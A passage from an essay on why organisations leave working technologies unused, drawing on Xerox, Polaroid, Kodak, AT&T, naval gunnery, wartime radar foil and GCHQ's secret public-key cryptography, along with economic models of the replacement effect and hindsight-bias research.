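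This shows that PARC was a good investment, but a laboratory can pay for itself and still produce results that its owner underuses. Xerox's decisions need to be judged separately. In the 1970s an Alto cost more than most offices would have paid, so declining to sell it was defensible. The refusal to release Interpress is harder to defend, because Xerox already sold laser printers, the language already existed, and its inventors were asking for permission to release it.

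Xerox struggled even in its core business, copiers. In the mid-1970s competitors began to sell small, reliable copiers that needed little new science. Henderson and Clark report that Xerox took almost eight years to produce a competitive one and lost half its market share in that time. Its managers cared about copiers, so indifference to computers cannot fully explain why Xerox failed to use much of PARC's work.

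### Polaroid

Polaroid sold instant cameras cheaply and made its profit on the film. *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000) is a detailed case study of the company's response to digital photography. By 1989 Polaroid was spending about two-fifths of its R&D budget on digital imaging, and by 1992 it had a working digital camera prototype with much higher resolution than most rivals offered. It did not start selling the camera until 1996, when some forty other companies were already in the market.

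Senior managers at Polaroid did not believe a camera could make money without film. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Business Case For An Open Mind*, they overruled the digital group, which had to work on a digital X-ray machine instead. That product fit their beliefs because hospitals would keep buying film for its images. It failed, and Polaroid declared bankruptcy in 2001.

Polaroid therefore had the science but not the other abilities a digital camera business required, such as making electronics cheaply and replacing models quickly. It had not built them because its managers saw no profit in that business. The result resembles lockout, although the cause was a belief about profit and not a lack of research. The belief was not foolish, since many companies that did enter the market earned little from digital cameras. (Accounts of Kodak, the largest film maker, have also tended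 to blame inertia, as Vinokurova (2023) notes in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, but Kodak also had film profits to protect.)

### Which theories predict failure?

Saying that Xerox lacked the capacity to absorb PARC's work explains its failure only if an observer could have measured that capacity without knowing the outcome. R&D spending, the usual measure, would have led a forecaster to expect success, because Xerox and Polaroid both spent heavily on the technologies they failed to exploit. Zahra and George's division between potential and realised capacity allows for such cases, but "low realised capacity" only redescribes the failure unless there is separate evidence for it, such as a count of how many people had worked both in the laboratory and in the rest of the company.

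Newer measures can have the same defect. Rho, Fabrizi and Lippert (2021), in *Employee Characteristics, Absorptive Capacity and Innovation*, found that New Zealand companies with more absorptive capacity were more likely to innovate. But the statistical model behind their measure uses four kinds of innovation as signs of absorptive capacity, so part of the relationship is built into the measure. Cohen and Levinthal also had to explain one of their own results after the fact. They had classed computer science as an applied field, but it behaved like a basic science in the data, and they suggested that its rapid progress might be the reason.

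Langlois (1994), in *Cognition and Capabilities*, concluded from the history of the computer industry that an organisation's inertia depends on how well its way of thinking fits the change it faces. This is plausible, but a poor fit is easy to find after a company has failed.

The theory of architectural knowledge does better, because an engineer can examine a new design before it reaches the market, list which connections between parts have changed, and check whether anyone in the company is responsible for them. At Kasper in 1973, this check would have pointed to the gap mechanism. The theory also predicts that a company will keep improving its components while misjudging the rival product, as both Kasper and GCA did. However, Henderson and Clark applied it to an industry whose winners they already knew. They did not count the architectural changes that established companies elsewhere had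 survived, and without that count nobody can say how much a changed design raises the risk of failure.

Using Chesbrough's account and Tripsas and Gavetti's, an outsider could also predict early on that managers will back technology that earns money in the way they are used to. This prediction holds for the laser printer, the Alto, the X-ray machine and the digital camera. It does not show which technology deserves backing, since managers backed both the laser printer, which made a fortune, and the X-ray machine, which flopped.

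A competency trap is harder to identify in advance, because someone has to know that the unfamiliar method is better. To find out, an organisation has to fund enough practice with it in one group, and managers have to wait until the practice is complete before comparing that group's results with the established method's. In the example of the team scoring 80, the old method would probably still look best if the trial stopped after three projects.

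## When does it pay a company to leave a working technology on the shelf?

Polaroid's managers held back a digital camera because they saw no profit in a camera without film. That kind of conclusion can be correct. A company that understands a technology and has everything it needs to use it may still earn more by leaving it alone, most often because the new product would take sales from an old one. Whether holding back pays depends largely on whether anyone else could bring the technology to market.

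### The replacement effect

The economist Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Allocation of Resources for Invention*, compared what a cheaper production process is worth to a monopolist with what it is worth to an inventor who has no existing business to protect. Take a market in which the price is P = 100 − Q, where Q is the number of units sold, and each unit costs 60 to make. A monopolist's profit is

(100 − Q − 60) × Q = 40Q − Q²

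Profit is highest at Q = 20, where the price is 80 and the profit is 20 × 20 = 400. If a new process cuts the unit cost to 40, profit becomes 60Q − Q², which is highest at Q = 30. The price falls to 70 and the profit rises to 30 × 30 = 900. A monopolist with no competitors to fear gains 500 from the new process.

Suppose instead that an outsider holds the patent on the process. The outsider would also like to charge 70, but the old monopolist can still make the product for 60 and would undercut any price above that. So the outsider charges 60 (strictly, a fraction less), sells 40 units and earns (60 − 40) × 40 = 800. In Arrow's version, the inventor licenses the process to a competitive industry for a royalty of 20 on each of 40 units and also earns 800.

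The monopolist would earn 900 with the process, more than the outsider would, but 400 of that only replaces profit it was already making. Jean Tirole later named this the replacement effect (Gilbert 2006, *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*).

The effect can keep a working process out of use. If installing it costs 600, the outsider would gain 200 by doing so, while the secure monopolist would lose 100. But if the monopolist did install it, consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, would rise from 200 to 450. Adding that 250 to the monopolist's extra 500 gives a total benefit of 750, more than the 600 installation cost. Leaving the process unused is therefore better for the monopolist's owners but worse for owners and customers combined, so anyone who calls it underused has to specify whose benefit they are counting.

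Arrow also showed that the effect is proportionally weakest for large improvements. A process that cuts the unit cost only to 59 is worth about 20 to the secure monopolist and 40 to the outsider. One that cuts it to 10 is worth 1,625 to the monopolist and 2,025 to the outsider. Economists call the second innovation drastic because the outsider's best price, 55, is below the monopolist's old cost, so the old process can't compete.

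### What a rival changes

Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent in its market. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption. If an outsider can get the process first, it would charge 60 and take every customer, and the monopolist would lose its 400. The monopolist therefore gains the full 900 by getting the process before the outsider does.

| Who gets the process | Profit without it | Profit with it | Gain |
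|---|---|---|---|
| Secure monopolist | 400 | 900 | 500 |
| Outsider | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| Monopolist who would otherwise lose the market | 0 | 900 | 900 |

In an auction for the patent, the threatened monopolist would outbid the outsider, even if it were somewhat worse at research, because the patent is worth 100 more to it. One company holding both processes can charge 70, while an outsider has to stay below 60. For the same reason, an outsider who already holds the patent could sell it to the monopolist for anything between 800 and 900, and both would be better off. Customers would then pay 70 instead of 60.

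Suppose installation costs 600 again and nobody can patent the process. Whoever installs it first is safe, because a second company with the same costs would push the price down to 40 and never recover its 600. A monopolist threatened by a rival therefore installs the process, since 900 − 600 = 300 is better than nothing. The secure monopolist had the same process, cost and customers, but left the process on the shelf because it faced no such threat.

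A patent can undo this result, because it lets a company block a rival without using the technology. Suppose that inventing and patenting the process costs 100 and installing it costs another 600. A monopolist that does both ends up with 900 − 700 = 200. If it patents the process without installing it, it keeps its old 400 and ends up with 400 − 100 = 300. The monopolist therefore invents the process to keep the rival out, and then shelves it.

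*Sleeping Patents and Compulsory Licensing* shows that a company facing an uncertain market may also patent now and wait to launch, with no wish to block anyone. Suppose a launch costs 100, and in a year the company will learn whether the product is worth 180 or 40, with equal chances. Launching today earns 110 − 100 = 10 on average. Waiting, and launching only if the product is worth 180, earns 80 half the time, or 40 on average, minus whatever the delay costs. An observer can't tell from an idle patent alone whether the company is waiting for information or blocking rivals.

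Both sides of the argument have limits. Jennifer Reinganum pointed out in 1983 that research rarely finishes on a known date. The monopolist keeps collecting its 400 until somebody succeeds, so it has less reason than a newcomer to hurry when the innovation is drastic. Gilbert warns that Arrow's ranking, which applies to cheaper processes, may not hold for new products, because a monopolist can keep selling the old product alongside the new one and charge different customers different prices. In the model in *Product Innovation Incentives*, a monopolist has more reason to introduce a new product than a newcomer that would have to compete with the old product, provided that the new product is better.

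Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, argued that a company's incentive to improve depends in practice on whether a better offer would win profitable sales from competitors. A company that will make those sales anyway has little reason to improve. Mergers can create this situation. In 2004 the US Federal Trade Commission declined to challenge the merger of Genzyme and Novazyme, the only two companies developing enzyme replacements for Pompe disease, a rare genetic disorder. The Commission's chairman reasoned that economists had established no general causal link between competition and innovation. Shapiro thought regulators should presume that such a merger slows research unless the companies can show otherwise.

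### Customers and the disk-drive industry

In *The Innovator's Dilemma*, the business scholar Clayton Christensen (1997) offered a different reason why successful companies leave working technologies unused. He studied makers of hard disk drives because companies in that industry rose and fell quickly.

Established disk drive makers were good at the kinds of innovation their customers asked for. They led the industry in developing expensive new recording heads, for example, but were slow to adopt smaller drives. Around 1980, mainframe makers bought 14-inch drives and wanted capacities of 300 to 400 megabytes. The first 8-inch drives held 10 to 40 megabytes, and new companies sold them to minicomputer makers, who wanted smaller drives. Capacity then grew faster than customers' needs, and within a few years 8-inch drives held enough for many mainframes. Two-thirds of the 14-inch manufacturers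 never introduced an 8-inch model, and those that did were about two years behind the new companies.

Christensen called such a technology disruptive. At first it is worse by the standards of the industry's main customers, but it is smaller, cheaper or simpler, so other customers buy it. It then improves until the main customers want it too. People now use the term for almost any upheaval. Konno (2026) reviewed 149 documents on the theory and proposed a new definition.

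In his account, customers steer a company's money even when nobody at the top decides against the new technology. Engineers at Seagate, a leading maker of 5.25-inch drives for desktop computers, had working 3.5-inch prototypes by early 1985. The marketing staff showed them to existing customers, who were not interested because they wanted more capacity. Sales forecasts fell and managers cancelled the project. Conner Peripherals, started by a Seagate co-founder, sold 3.5-inch drives to Compaq for portable computers. Seagate later sold 3.5-inch drives too, mostly to the desktop makers that had been buying its larger ones.

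Christensen saw this as a point against the replacement effect. In 1985 a 3.5-inch drive would have taken few sales from Seagate's main product, because different customers would have bought it. By the time Seagate launched one, it competed mainly with Seagate's own drives. A company that holds back a product for fear of losing existing sales may therefore lose them because it waited.

Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, measured how much of established hard drive makers' delay in adopting 3.5-inch drives came from cannibalisation, meaning that the new drives would take sales from their own 5.25-inch drives. Igami used data from an annual trade publication that listed the world's drive makers, covering the change between the two sizes from 1981 to 1998. He estimated that cannibalisation can explain at least 57% of the gap between established companies and newcomers in adopting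 the new drives.

Comparing adoption dates could not have produced this figure, because established companies also differ from newcomers in their costs and in what they could gain by moving before a rival. In the working version of the paper, Igami (2013) explains how the estimate separates these influences. Igami used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers switched between the two sizes. Adding production costs made it possible to calculate the profit a company would have made in any year, with either kind of drive or both, for any number of competitors. Igami then found the costs of adopting the new technology that best explained what companies did each year, assuming that they weighed future profits sensibly.

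Igami then used the fitted model to simulate the industry's history under different conditions. In the 2013 version of the paper, the share of newcomers that had adopted the new drives was on average 10.3 percentage points higher than the share of established companies. One simulation removed cannibalisation by splitting each established company into a business that sold old drives and another that could launch new ones without regard to the first. This cut the gap to 5.3 points, a reduction of about half, which the published version revised to 57%. In another simulation, companies ignored how their own moves affected rivals, and the gap widened to 16.5 points. Arrow's effect and the reply to it were therefore both present in this industry and similar in size, since cannibalisation widened the gap by about 5 points and the wish to move before rivals narrowed it by about 6.

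The 2013 estimates also suggest that adopting the new drives cost established companies less than half as much as it cost newcomers. This counts against the idea that established companies were simply too slow and bureaucratic. However, the newcomers' figure includes the cost of setting up in the industry. When Igami subtracted what a company could recover by selling up, the newcomers' cost fell well below the established companies' cost, so newcomers may have been better at the innovation itself.

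The estimate does not refute Christensen, because Igami's model assumes that every company knows future demand perfectly, which rules out the mistake Christensen thought Seagate had made. Igami also chose these two sizes because they competed directly for desktop computers, which is where cannibalisation should be strongest. The 14-inch and 8-inch drives went into different machines, so the 57% may not apply to them. The study does show that a company could foresee demand accurately, face lower costs than its challengers, and still sensibly adopt a new technology later than they did.

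### Bell Laboratories and magnetic recording

In the 1930s Clarence Hickman, an engineer at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, built a telephone answering machine that recorded messages on magnetic tape. According to Gizmodo's *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years*, AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, soon ordered the laboratory to stop all research on magnetic storage. The historian Mark Clark found Hickman's notebook in the company's archive and published the story in *Suppressing Innovation* in 1993. He wrote that AT&T refused to develop magnetic recording for consumers and "actively discouraged its development and use by others".

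Hickman's machine worked, and managers understood what it could do. They feared that people would use the telephone less if they knew a conversation could be recorded. Business people might worry that a recording would be used in a contract dispute, and others would avoid private subjects. AT&T stood to lose existing profits, even though an answering machine would not have replaced a telephone call the way a small disk drive replaces a large one. When the old business is large enough, even a small expected loss can outweigh the gain from a promising product. If telephone service earned fifty times what answering machines could, a 2% fall in calls would cancel the gain.

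AT&T could act on this fear because it was close to being Arrow's secure monopolist. The Danish inventor Valdemar Poulsen had demonstrated magnetic recording by 1899, so the principle was publicly known. Other companies had offered answering machines based on the phonograph since the early 1920s. But AT&T controlled what customers could connect to its lines, and its opposition confined these machines to the private telephone systems of large firms. A rival that built a recorder could not sell it to ordinary telephone subscribers.

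Gizmodo's title is misleading because the sixty years refer to how long AT&T's decision stayed hidden. A post on the forum MetaFilter, *The very knowledge that it was possible to record a conversation* (2010), points this out and notes that recorders and answering machines reached the public much sooner. Magnetic answering machines went on sale in the United States in 1953, so the delay was closer to twenty years for this product, partly because of the war.

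Whether AT&T hurt its own interests by shelving the technology depends on how good its reasons were for expecting fewer calls. A trial in a few offices would not have settled this, because AT&T worried about what would happen once everybody knew that calls could be recorded. But some large firms already had phonograph machines on their private systems, and AT&T could have asked whether people there had become more guarded on the telephone. Asking would have cost far less than abandoning a line of research. If the answers had confirmed the fear, shelving the machine would have been profitable for AT&T but still a loss to its customers.

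### Kodak's digital camera

In 1975 Steve Sasson, an engineer at Kodak, built a digital camera. It weighed about 3.6 kilograms, took black-and-white pictures of 10,000 pixels and needed 23 seconds to store each one on a cassette. According to the popular story, managers shelved the invention to protect film sales, and digital photography then destroyed the company, which filed for bankruptcy in 2012.

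Vinokurova and Rahul Kapoor checked this story against Kodak's internal documents and interviews with 27 people who had made or influenced its decisions. They found little of the inertia that other writers describe. By 1970 Kodak had committed itself to putting electronics in its cameras. In 1978 it forecast that digital photography would replace film in the 2000s, which is roughly what happened. In the 1980s it did 2% of industrial research in the United States. It set up separate units for digital technology, launched dozens of digital products, and later hired two chief executives from outside who had succeeded in digital businesses. In the mid-2000s it was among the leading sellers of digital cameras.

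The people interviewed had spent an average of 24 years at Kodak and had some reason to remember their efforts kindly. But the evidence for the forecast and the products does not depend on their memories, and outsiders were also impressed for a time. *Organisational Responses to Discontinuous Innovation* (Macher and Richman, 2004) presented Kodak's digital imaging as one of three "success stories" of established companies coping with new technology, alongside Motorola's cellular telephones and IBM's personal computer. Kodak was bankrupt eight years later, which shows the risk of judging a company's competence by its results at any one date.

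Vinokurova and Kapoor give three reasons why the effort failed. First, until the late 1990s Kodak's leaders expected digital products to be as profitable as film. Second, nobody knew which products customers would want, or when. Third, film kept growing. The first digital cameras went on sale in the mid-1980s, but consumers did not buy many until the late 1990s, so for more than ten years film looked like the better business in every comparison. Kodak kept changing its strategy and its chief executives, and employees lost confidence in where the company was going.

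The first of these reasons resembles the replacement effect but, unlike it, is a mistake. A secure monopolist is right to weigh a new product's profits against the old profits it would otherwise keep, but Kodak had forecast that it would not keep its film profits. If film was going to disappear whatever Kodak did, a digital business that earned a tenth as much was still worth having, and comparing it with film made it look like a failure. The comparison did little harm in 1980, when Kodak had some twenty years of film sales ahead, but it was much harder to defend by the mid-1990s.

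A better comparison might not have saved Kodak. The monopolist in Gilbert and Newbery's argument gains 900 because moving first keeps the rival out. Kodak could not have kept Sony, Canon and other electronics companies out of digital cameras by launching one early, and trying would have hastened the decline of film. Selling Sasson's camera in 1975 was never a realistic choice, and Kodak spent heavily on its successors. The company's bankruptcy is good evidence that digital cameras could not replace the profits from film, but it does little to show that Kodak had left a valuable technology on the shelf.

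## Why have armed forces and governments left capabilities unused?

Navies and intelligence agencies have no sales to lose to a new technology, so they lack the usual commercial reason for leaving one unused. They may still hold back because senior officers designed the equipment that a reform would replace, or because an enemy could copy anything it sees in use. Secrecy can delay copying, but it also makes it harder for an organisation's own people to learn what capabilities they have.

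### Continuous-aim gunfire

Before 1898 a naval gunner set the barrel for the estimated range and waited for the ship's roll to bring his sights onto the target. He had to press the firing button slightly early to allow for his reaction time. Some guns had telescope sights, but these were lashed to the barrel and recoiled into the gunner's eye. In 1898 Percy Scott, captain of the British ship *Scylla*, watched his crews practising in rough weather and noticed that one man was shooting better than the rest. Without realising it, the man was working his elevating gear back and forth to follow the target as the ship rolled.

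Scott altered the equipment so that every gunner could do the same. He changed the gear ratio so that the barrel moved up and down easily, mounted the telescope so that it no longer recoiled with the gun, and rigged a small moving target at the muzzle for daily practice. As the historian Elting Morison (1950) notes, Scott invented none of the parts. An American officer, Bradley Fiske, had put a telescope sight on a ship in 1892 and sketched the idea of continuous aim. His commanding officer judged the sight useless, and Fiske turned to designing a range finder.

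William Sims, a junior American officer, learned the method from Scott in 1900, when both were serving off China. He tried it on his own ship and sent Washington thirteen reports over two years. Officials filed the early ones and forgot them. Sims then used more offensive language and sent copies to other officers. The Chief of the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the Navy's guns, replied that American equipment was as good as British and that continuous aim was impossible. The Bureau's experiments had shown that five men could not move a six-inch gun fast enough to make up for a roll of five degrees in ten seconds.

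The Bureau had run those experiments on solid ground. At sea a balanced barrel tends to keep pointing in the same direction while the ship rolls beneath it, so inertia helps the gunner. On land the crew had to swing the barrel's whole mass against its inertia. Gunners on Scott's ships and some American ones were already doing what the Bureau had calculated to be impossible. Sims finally wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt, who brought him home late in 1902 and made him Inspector of Target Practice.

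Morison estimates that accuracy in both navies rose by about 3,000% in six years. In 1899 five American ships fired for five minutes each at an old lightship 1,600 yards away and hit it twice. Six years later a single gunner scored fifteen hits in one minute at the same range, on a target 75 feet by 25. That is almost 190 times as many hits per minute of firing, but it compares a whole squadron with one gunner, who was probably exceptional. It is also unclear how much of the improvement was due to Scott. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1909) mocked a writer who had credited it entirely to Scott's training system.

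The Bureau's officials had reason to resist, since Sims was criticising gear they had designed. The Navy had also just won a war with Spain, although only 121 of its 9,500 shots had hit anything. Morison gives most weight to a less conscious motive, the wish to protect a settled way of life. After 1903 the gunnery officer, until then a minor figure, became one of the most powerful people on a ship, and promotions soon reflected this. This motive is hard to prove, since the officers, as Morison allows, may not have recognised it themselves. But the two-year delay is still a clear case of underuse, because the faulty test is on record and the Bureau could easily have repeated it on a ship.

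### The mitrailleuse

When France went to war with Prussia in 1870, its army had a secret weapon, the mitrailleuse, an early machine gun with 25 barrels. Production had begun in 1866, and 215 were built before the war, according to Military Wiki. The army guarded the gun so closely that almost nobody knew how to operate it, according to HistoryNet. French commanders used it like artillery, firing at long range. At that distance it was inaccurate and weak, and the Prussians' Krupp guns easily outclassed it.

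Four years was long enough to train crews for 215 guns and to find out at what range they worked best, but training would have shown the weapon to many more people. To preserve surprise, the army gave up the practice its crews needed to benefit from it. Secrecy may not be entirely to blame. Forgotten Weapons' *Reffye Mitrailleuse Video* points out that nobody had much experience with such weapons, so an open programme might have made the same mistake at first, though it would have had a chance to correct the mistake before the war. Even with better tactics, France would still have had bronze muzzle-loading cannon against steel breech-loaders.

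### Foil strips and the fear of being copied

By 1942 British scientists had found that aircraft could confuse German radar by dropping strips of metal-coated paper or foil, codenamed Window, which returned echoes like a bomber's. Arthur Harris, who commanded the RAF's bombers, wanted to use Window to protect his crews. Sholto Douglas of Fighter Command objected, and the War Cabinet decided that the risks outweighed the benefits, according to the blog The History Man at Large (2011). The main risk was that Germany would copy the strips and blind British radar.

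Germany already had radar-jamming strips. *Düppel considerations* reports that German scientists had known of them and tested their properties since 1941, but that the rules forbade any reference to the subject. The ban probably made it harder for German radar crews to prepare. According to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*, Germany held back for the same reason as Britain, because using the strips would have shown the enemy how to counter its own radar.

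This choice can be written as a game between two players. Suppose that foil is worth *g* a month to a country's own bombers, and that the enemy's foil costs its defences *c* a month. The war will last *T* more months, and whoever uses foil first has *k* months before the other side follows. Compared with neither side using foil, going first is worth

gT − c(T − k)

and following is worth g(T − k) − cT. If both start at once, each gets (g − c)T. With the invented values g = 4, c = 6, T = 12 and k = 2 for both countries, the results are:

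| | Germany waits | Germany uses foil |
|---|---|---|
| **Britain waits** | 0 for both | Britain −32, Germany −12 |
| **Britain uses foil** | Britain −12, Germany −32 | −24 for both |

If Germany is going to wait, Britain should wait too, since 0 is better than −12. If Germany is about to use foil, Britain should use it immediately, since −24 is better than −32. Each side's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. With these numbers, Britain should wait if it thinks the chance of an immediate German attack with foil is below 60%.

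Both countries could be right to wait only if each cared more about damage to its own defences than about an equal advantage for its bombers, which is plausible for governments whose cities were being bombed. If one side's gain always equalled the other's loss, at least one of them would benefit from going first because of the head start.

By the spring of 1943, Harris could argue that most German bombers were in Russia, few were raiding Britain, and far more British bombers were flying to Germany than a year earlier. Raising Britain's *g* to 8 and lowering its *c* to 2 to reflect this makes going first worth 96 − 20 = 76. Using foil is now Britain's better choice whatever Germany does (if Germany starts at once, Britain gets 72 by doing the same and 56 by following late).

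Harris received permission on 15 July and chose Hamburg for the first trial. *Operation Gomorrah is launched* reports that the RAF lost only 12 of 791 aircraft on the night of 24 July. More than 1,500 civilians died in that raid, and another raid a few days later caused a firestorm, so "worthwhile" here can only mean worthwhile to the RAF.

Waiting was reasonable in 1942 if ministers expected heavy German raids to continue. It is harder to defend after early 1943. Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips* says that tests had by then shown the strips would be highly successful. On that view, the avoidable delay was a few months. Ministers might not have acted sooner if they had known that Germany had the strips too. An enemy who already has them can reply faster, which makes going first less attractive, but he may also be about to use them, which makes waiting more dangerous.

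### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

The strips' owners understood what they were withholding, but GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, did not foresee the main uses of the encryption method it withheld.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and someone had to deliver it safely. Armed forces needed enormous quantities of keys. Cutting the cost of distributing them by even 10% would have significantly reduced the British military's security budget, according to *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (Singh, 1999). In 1969 the military asked James Ellis of GCHQ to look into the problem.

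Ellis found a wartime report from Bell Telephone that proposed masking a telephone call with noise. The recipient would add the noise to the line and could then subtract it, which an eavesdropper could not do because only the recipient knew exactly what noise he had added. Sender and recipient could therefore communicate securely without sharing a secret beforehand. In January 1970 Ellis proved, in *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, that digital messages could in theory work the same way. His proof relied on impossibly large tables of numbers, so it was not a usable system.

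Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician, found a usable method of public-key encryption in 1973, within weeks of joining GCHQ. The receiver picks two large prime numbers, P and Q, and gives out only their product, N. The sender writes the message as a number, raises it to the power N, divides the result by N and sends the remainder. Decoding requires P and Q, which are very hard to recover from N if they are large enough.

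With P = 5 and Q = 7, for example, N is 35. To send the message 2, the sender divides 2³⁵ by 35 and sends the remainder, 18. To decode it, the receiver first finds a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by P and divided by Q − 1. Here that is 5, since 5 × 5 = 25 = 4 × 6 + 1. Doing the same with P and Q swapped gives 3, since 7 × 3 = 21 = 5 × 4 + 1. The receiver then divides 18⁵ by 7 and 18³ by 5. Both leave a remainder of 2, and the only number below 35 that leaves 2 when divided by either 7 or 5 is 2, the original message.

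Malcolm Williamson, a colleague and old schoolfriend of Cocks, tried and failed to find a mistake in this, but came up with another method, which he described in January 1974 in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*. In a simpler version, both sides know a number x. One picks a secret number a and sends xᵃ, and the other picks b and sends xᵇ. Each raises the number it receives to its own secret power, so both end up with xᵃᵇ, which they can use as a key. The arithmetic is done with remainders or in a similar finite system, which makes it hard for an eavesdropper to work out a or b from the numbers sent.

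GCHQ told its allies about non-secret encryption but did not build a system. Managers considered it carefully and decided, "quite correctly at the time", that it was too expensive, Cocks said in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*. Computers were slow, and a scheme meant to save money would have needed special hardware. Doubt about security also played a part. Williamson (1976) wrote in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* that he had "come to doubt the whole theory" because he could not prove his method secure, though he conceded that nobody could prove ordinary ciphers secure either.

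In the same note, Williamson guessed that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key, and he thought that current technology was good enough to build a system. Five minutes was far too slow for encrypting conversations, and a minicomputer was no use to a soldier with a radio. That delay might have been tolerable between a few headquarters that needed one new key a day for an ordinary cipher. GCHQ's decision therefore looks sound for the mass communications that had prompted the work, but less clearly so for a small trial.

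Outsiders soon caught up. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and Williamson's method in 1976. Bomgardner recounts in *Non-Secret Encryption* that in October of that year an official at the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, concluded that non-secret encryption was "a 'SECRET' no longer". In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found the method now called RSA, which includes Cocks's method as a special case. GCHQ nevertheless kept its own part secret until December 1997. It considered an announcement in 1984 but dropped the plan during the uproar over *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a retired intelligence officer.

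GCHQ saw nonsecret encryption as a way of managing keys. It did the work because distributing keys was a burden, and Ellis's 1970 report calls remote key setting a "very profitable use". Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, was therefore wrong to say that GCHQ missed this use. He also argued that it discovered the mathematics but not its significance.

Schneier is more convincing about digital signatures, which let anyone check who wrote a message. The owner of a private key uses it to transform the message, and others reverse the transformation with the public key. RSA can do this, and so can Cocks's special case of it, so from 1973 GCHQ had a latent capability to sign messages. Schneier suggests that the need did not occur to people who worked for a military hierarchy, where units already trust their superiors and have no reason to write to strangers. Cocks also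 admitted that he had not foreseen how technology would develop. Millions of strangers later wanted to exchange payment details over the internet.

Williamson wanted to publish in 1976 to block Diffie and Hellman's patent application. His managers refused, and by the early 1980s they had begun to regret it. When Diffie visited Ellis in 1982 and asked how he had invented the method, Ellis replied, according to Singh, "You people did much more with it than we did." In his classified memo of the meeting, which Bomgardner quotes, Ellis wrote that he had given away practically nothing.

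Given the cost of computing, it is not clear that GCHQ underused the method for its own purposes. The loss to everyone else was potentially much larger, but it lasted only until other people made the same discoveries, which took about four years in the case of RSA. If they had not, GCHQ might have kept withholding a technology that online commerce came to depend on, without knowing that it was valuable.

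### Differential cryptanalysis

Around 1974 an IBM team designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that became an American national standard in 1977. While designing it, they learned of a powerful way to attack ciphers. The attacker has the target machine encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. The unknown key affects both messages equally, so it cancels out when the attacker compares them at the start of each scrambling step. Some differences then pass through the cipher more often than they would by chance, and these reveal the key.

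The team that designed DES chose its scrambling tables to resist the attack now called differential cryptanalysis. According to *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994), the team published the cipher after discussions with the NSA but withheld the reasons for its design. Publishing them would have revealed the attack, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began working on the same technique in 1988 and later published it. Their attack on DES needed about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ chosen messages, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

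Coppersmith belonged to the design team and wanted to clear its name, because many people had taken the silence as a sign of a hidden weakness in DES. His account is supported by the cipher's tables, which resist the attack much better than random ones would, according to an article hosted by SolarSPELL. IBM had therefore withheld the technique from the public for well over a decade while making good use of it. An outsider who saw no publications about it would have been wrong to conclude that nobody had the capability or that its owners were neglecting it.

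### Adoption-capacity theory

In *The diffusion of military power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that whether a state adopts a new way of fighting depends on its cost, especially per unit, and on how far the armed forces must change to use it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory, and he calls the ability to make such changes organisational capital. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Diffusion of Military Power* summarises the conclusion that a state needs both the money and the ability to change its recruitment, training or operations. An expensive weapon that fits existing habits should therefore spread among rich states, while a cheap one that requires new habits should favour flexible organisations.

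Continuous-aim gunfire fits the theory well. New gears and sights cost little compared with a battleship, but the method required daily training and gave gunnery officers a new standing. As the theory predicts, resistance came from within the Navy, not from whoever paid for the equipment. The theory is less helpful in explaining the timing, because the Navy was much the same organisation in 1903 as in 1901, except that the President had put Sims in charge of target practice.

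Foil strips do not fit Horowitz's theory. They were very cheap, and dropping them from bombers required little reorganisation, so under the theory two air forces that had them should have used them quickly. Both held back because of what the enemy might do in return, a risk that is not part of either cost or organisational capital. However, the theory is mainly about how states respond once someone has introduced an innovation, and nobody had yet used foil in battle.

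Organisational capital is also difficult to measure. When Horowitz applied the theory to suicide bombing, he measured a terrorist group's flexibility by its age, expecting older groups to be more rigid. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF objected that this did not match the management research behind the theory, and proposed using the group's size instead. The two measures can give different results for a large new group or a small old one. Unless researchers choose between them before looking at who adopted the innovation, they can explain almost any result. Explaining a company's failure by its low absorptive capacity has the same weakness.

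## How common is underuse once hindsight is allowed for?

A collection of famous cases can't show how often organisations neglect something valuable. Penicillin, nuclear fission, the personal computer and public-key encryption all turned out to matter enormously, so people still ask who had them early and did little with them. Hardly anyone writes the history of a shelved project that would have failed anyway. Famous cases can also make each lapse look worse than it was, because the reader knows the outcome.

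### Knowing how the story ends

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975, reprinted 2003), students in Israel read short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. They then estimated how likely each of four possible outcomes had been. One group did not know what had happened. The other four groups each read an extra sentence presenting a different outcome as the true one, so three of them had false information.

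English-speaking students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a probability of 33.8% on average. Those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Across the experiment's six versions, the reported outcome seemed more likely in all 24 comparisons of this kind, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution from early defeats.

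Fischhoff then asked new groups to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely. When he asked others to guess what uninformed students had answered, they rated it 8.7 points more likely. Historians face much the same task when they ask what Fleming's colleagues should have expected of penicillin.

The effect may be less dependable than these figures suggest. The entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one successful replication and two failed ones. The successful one, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations.

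### What a good screen leaves behind

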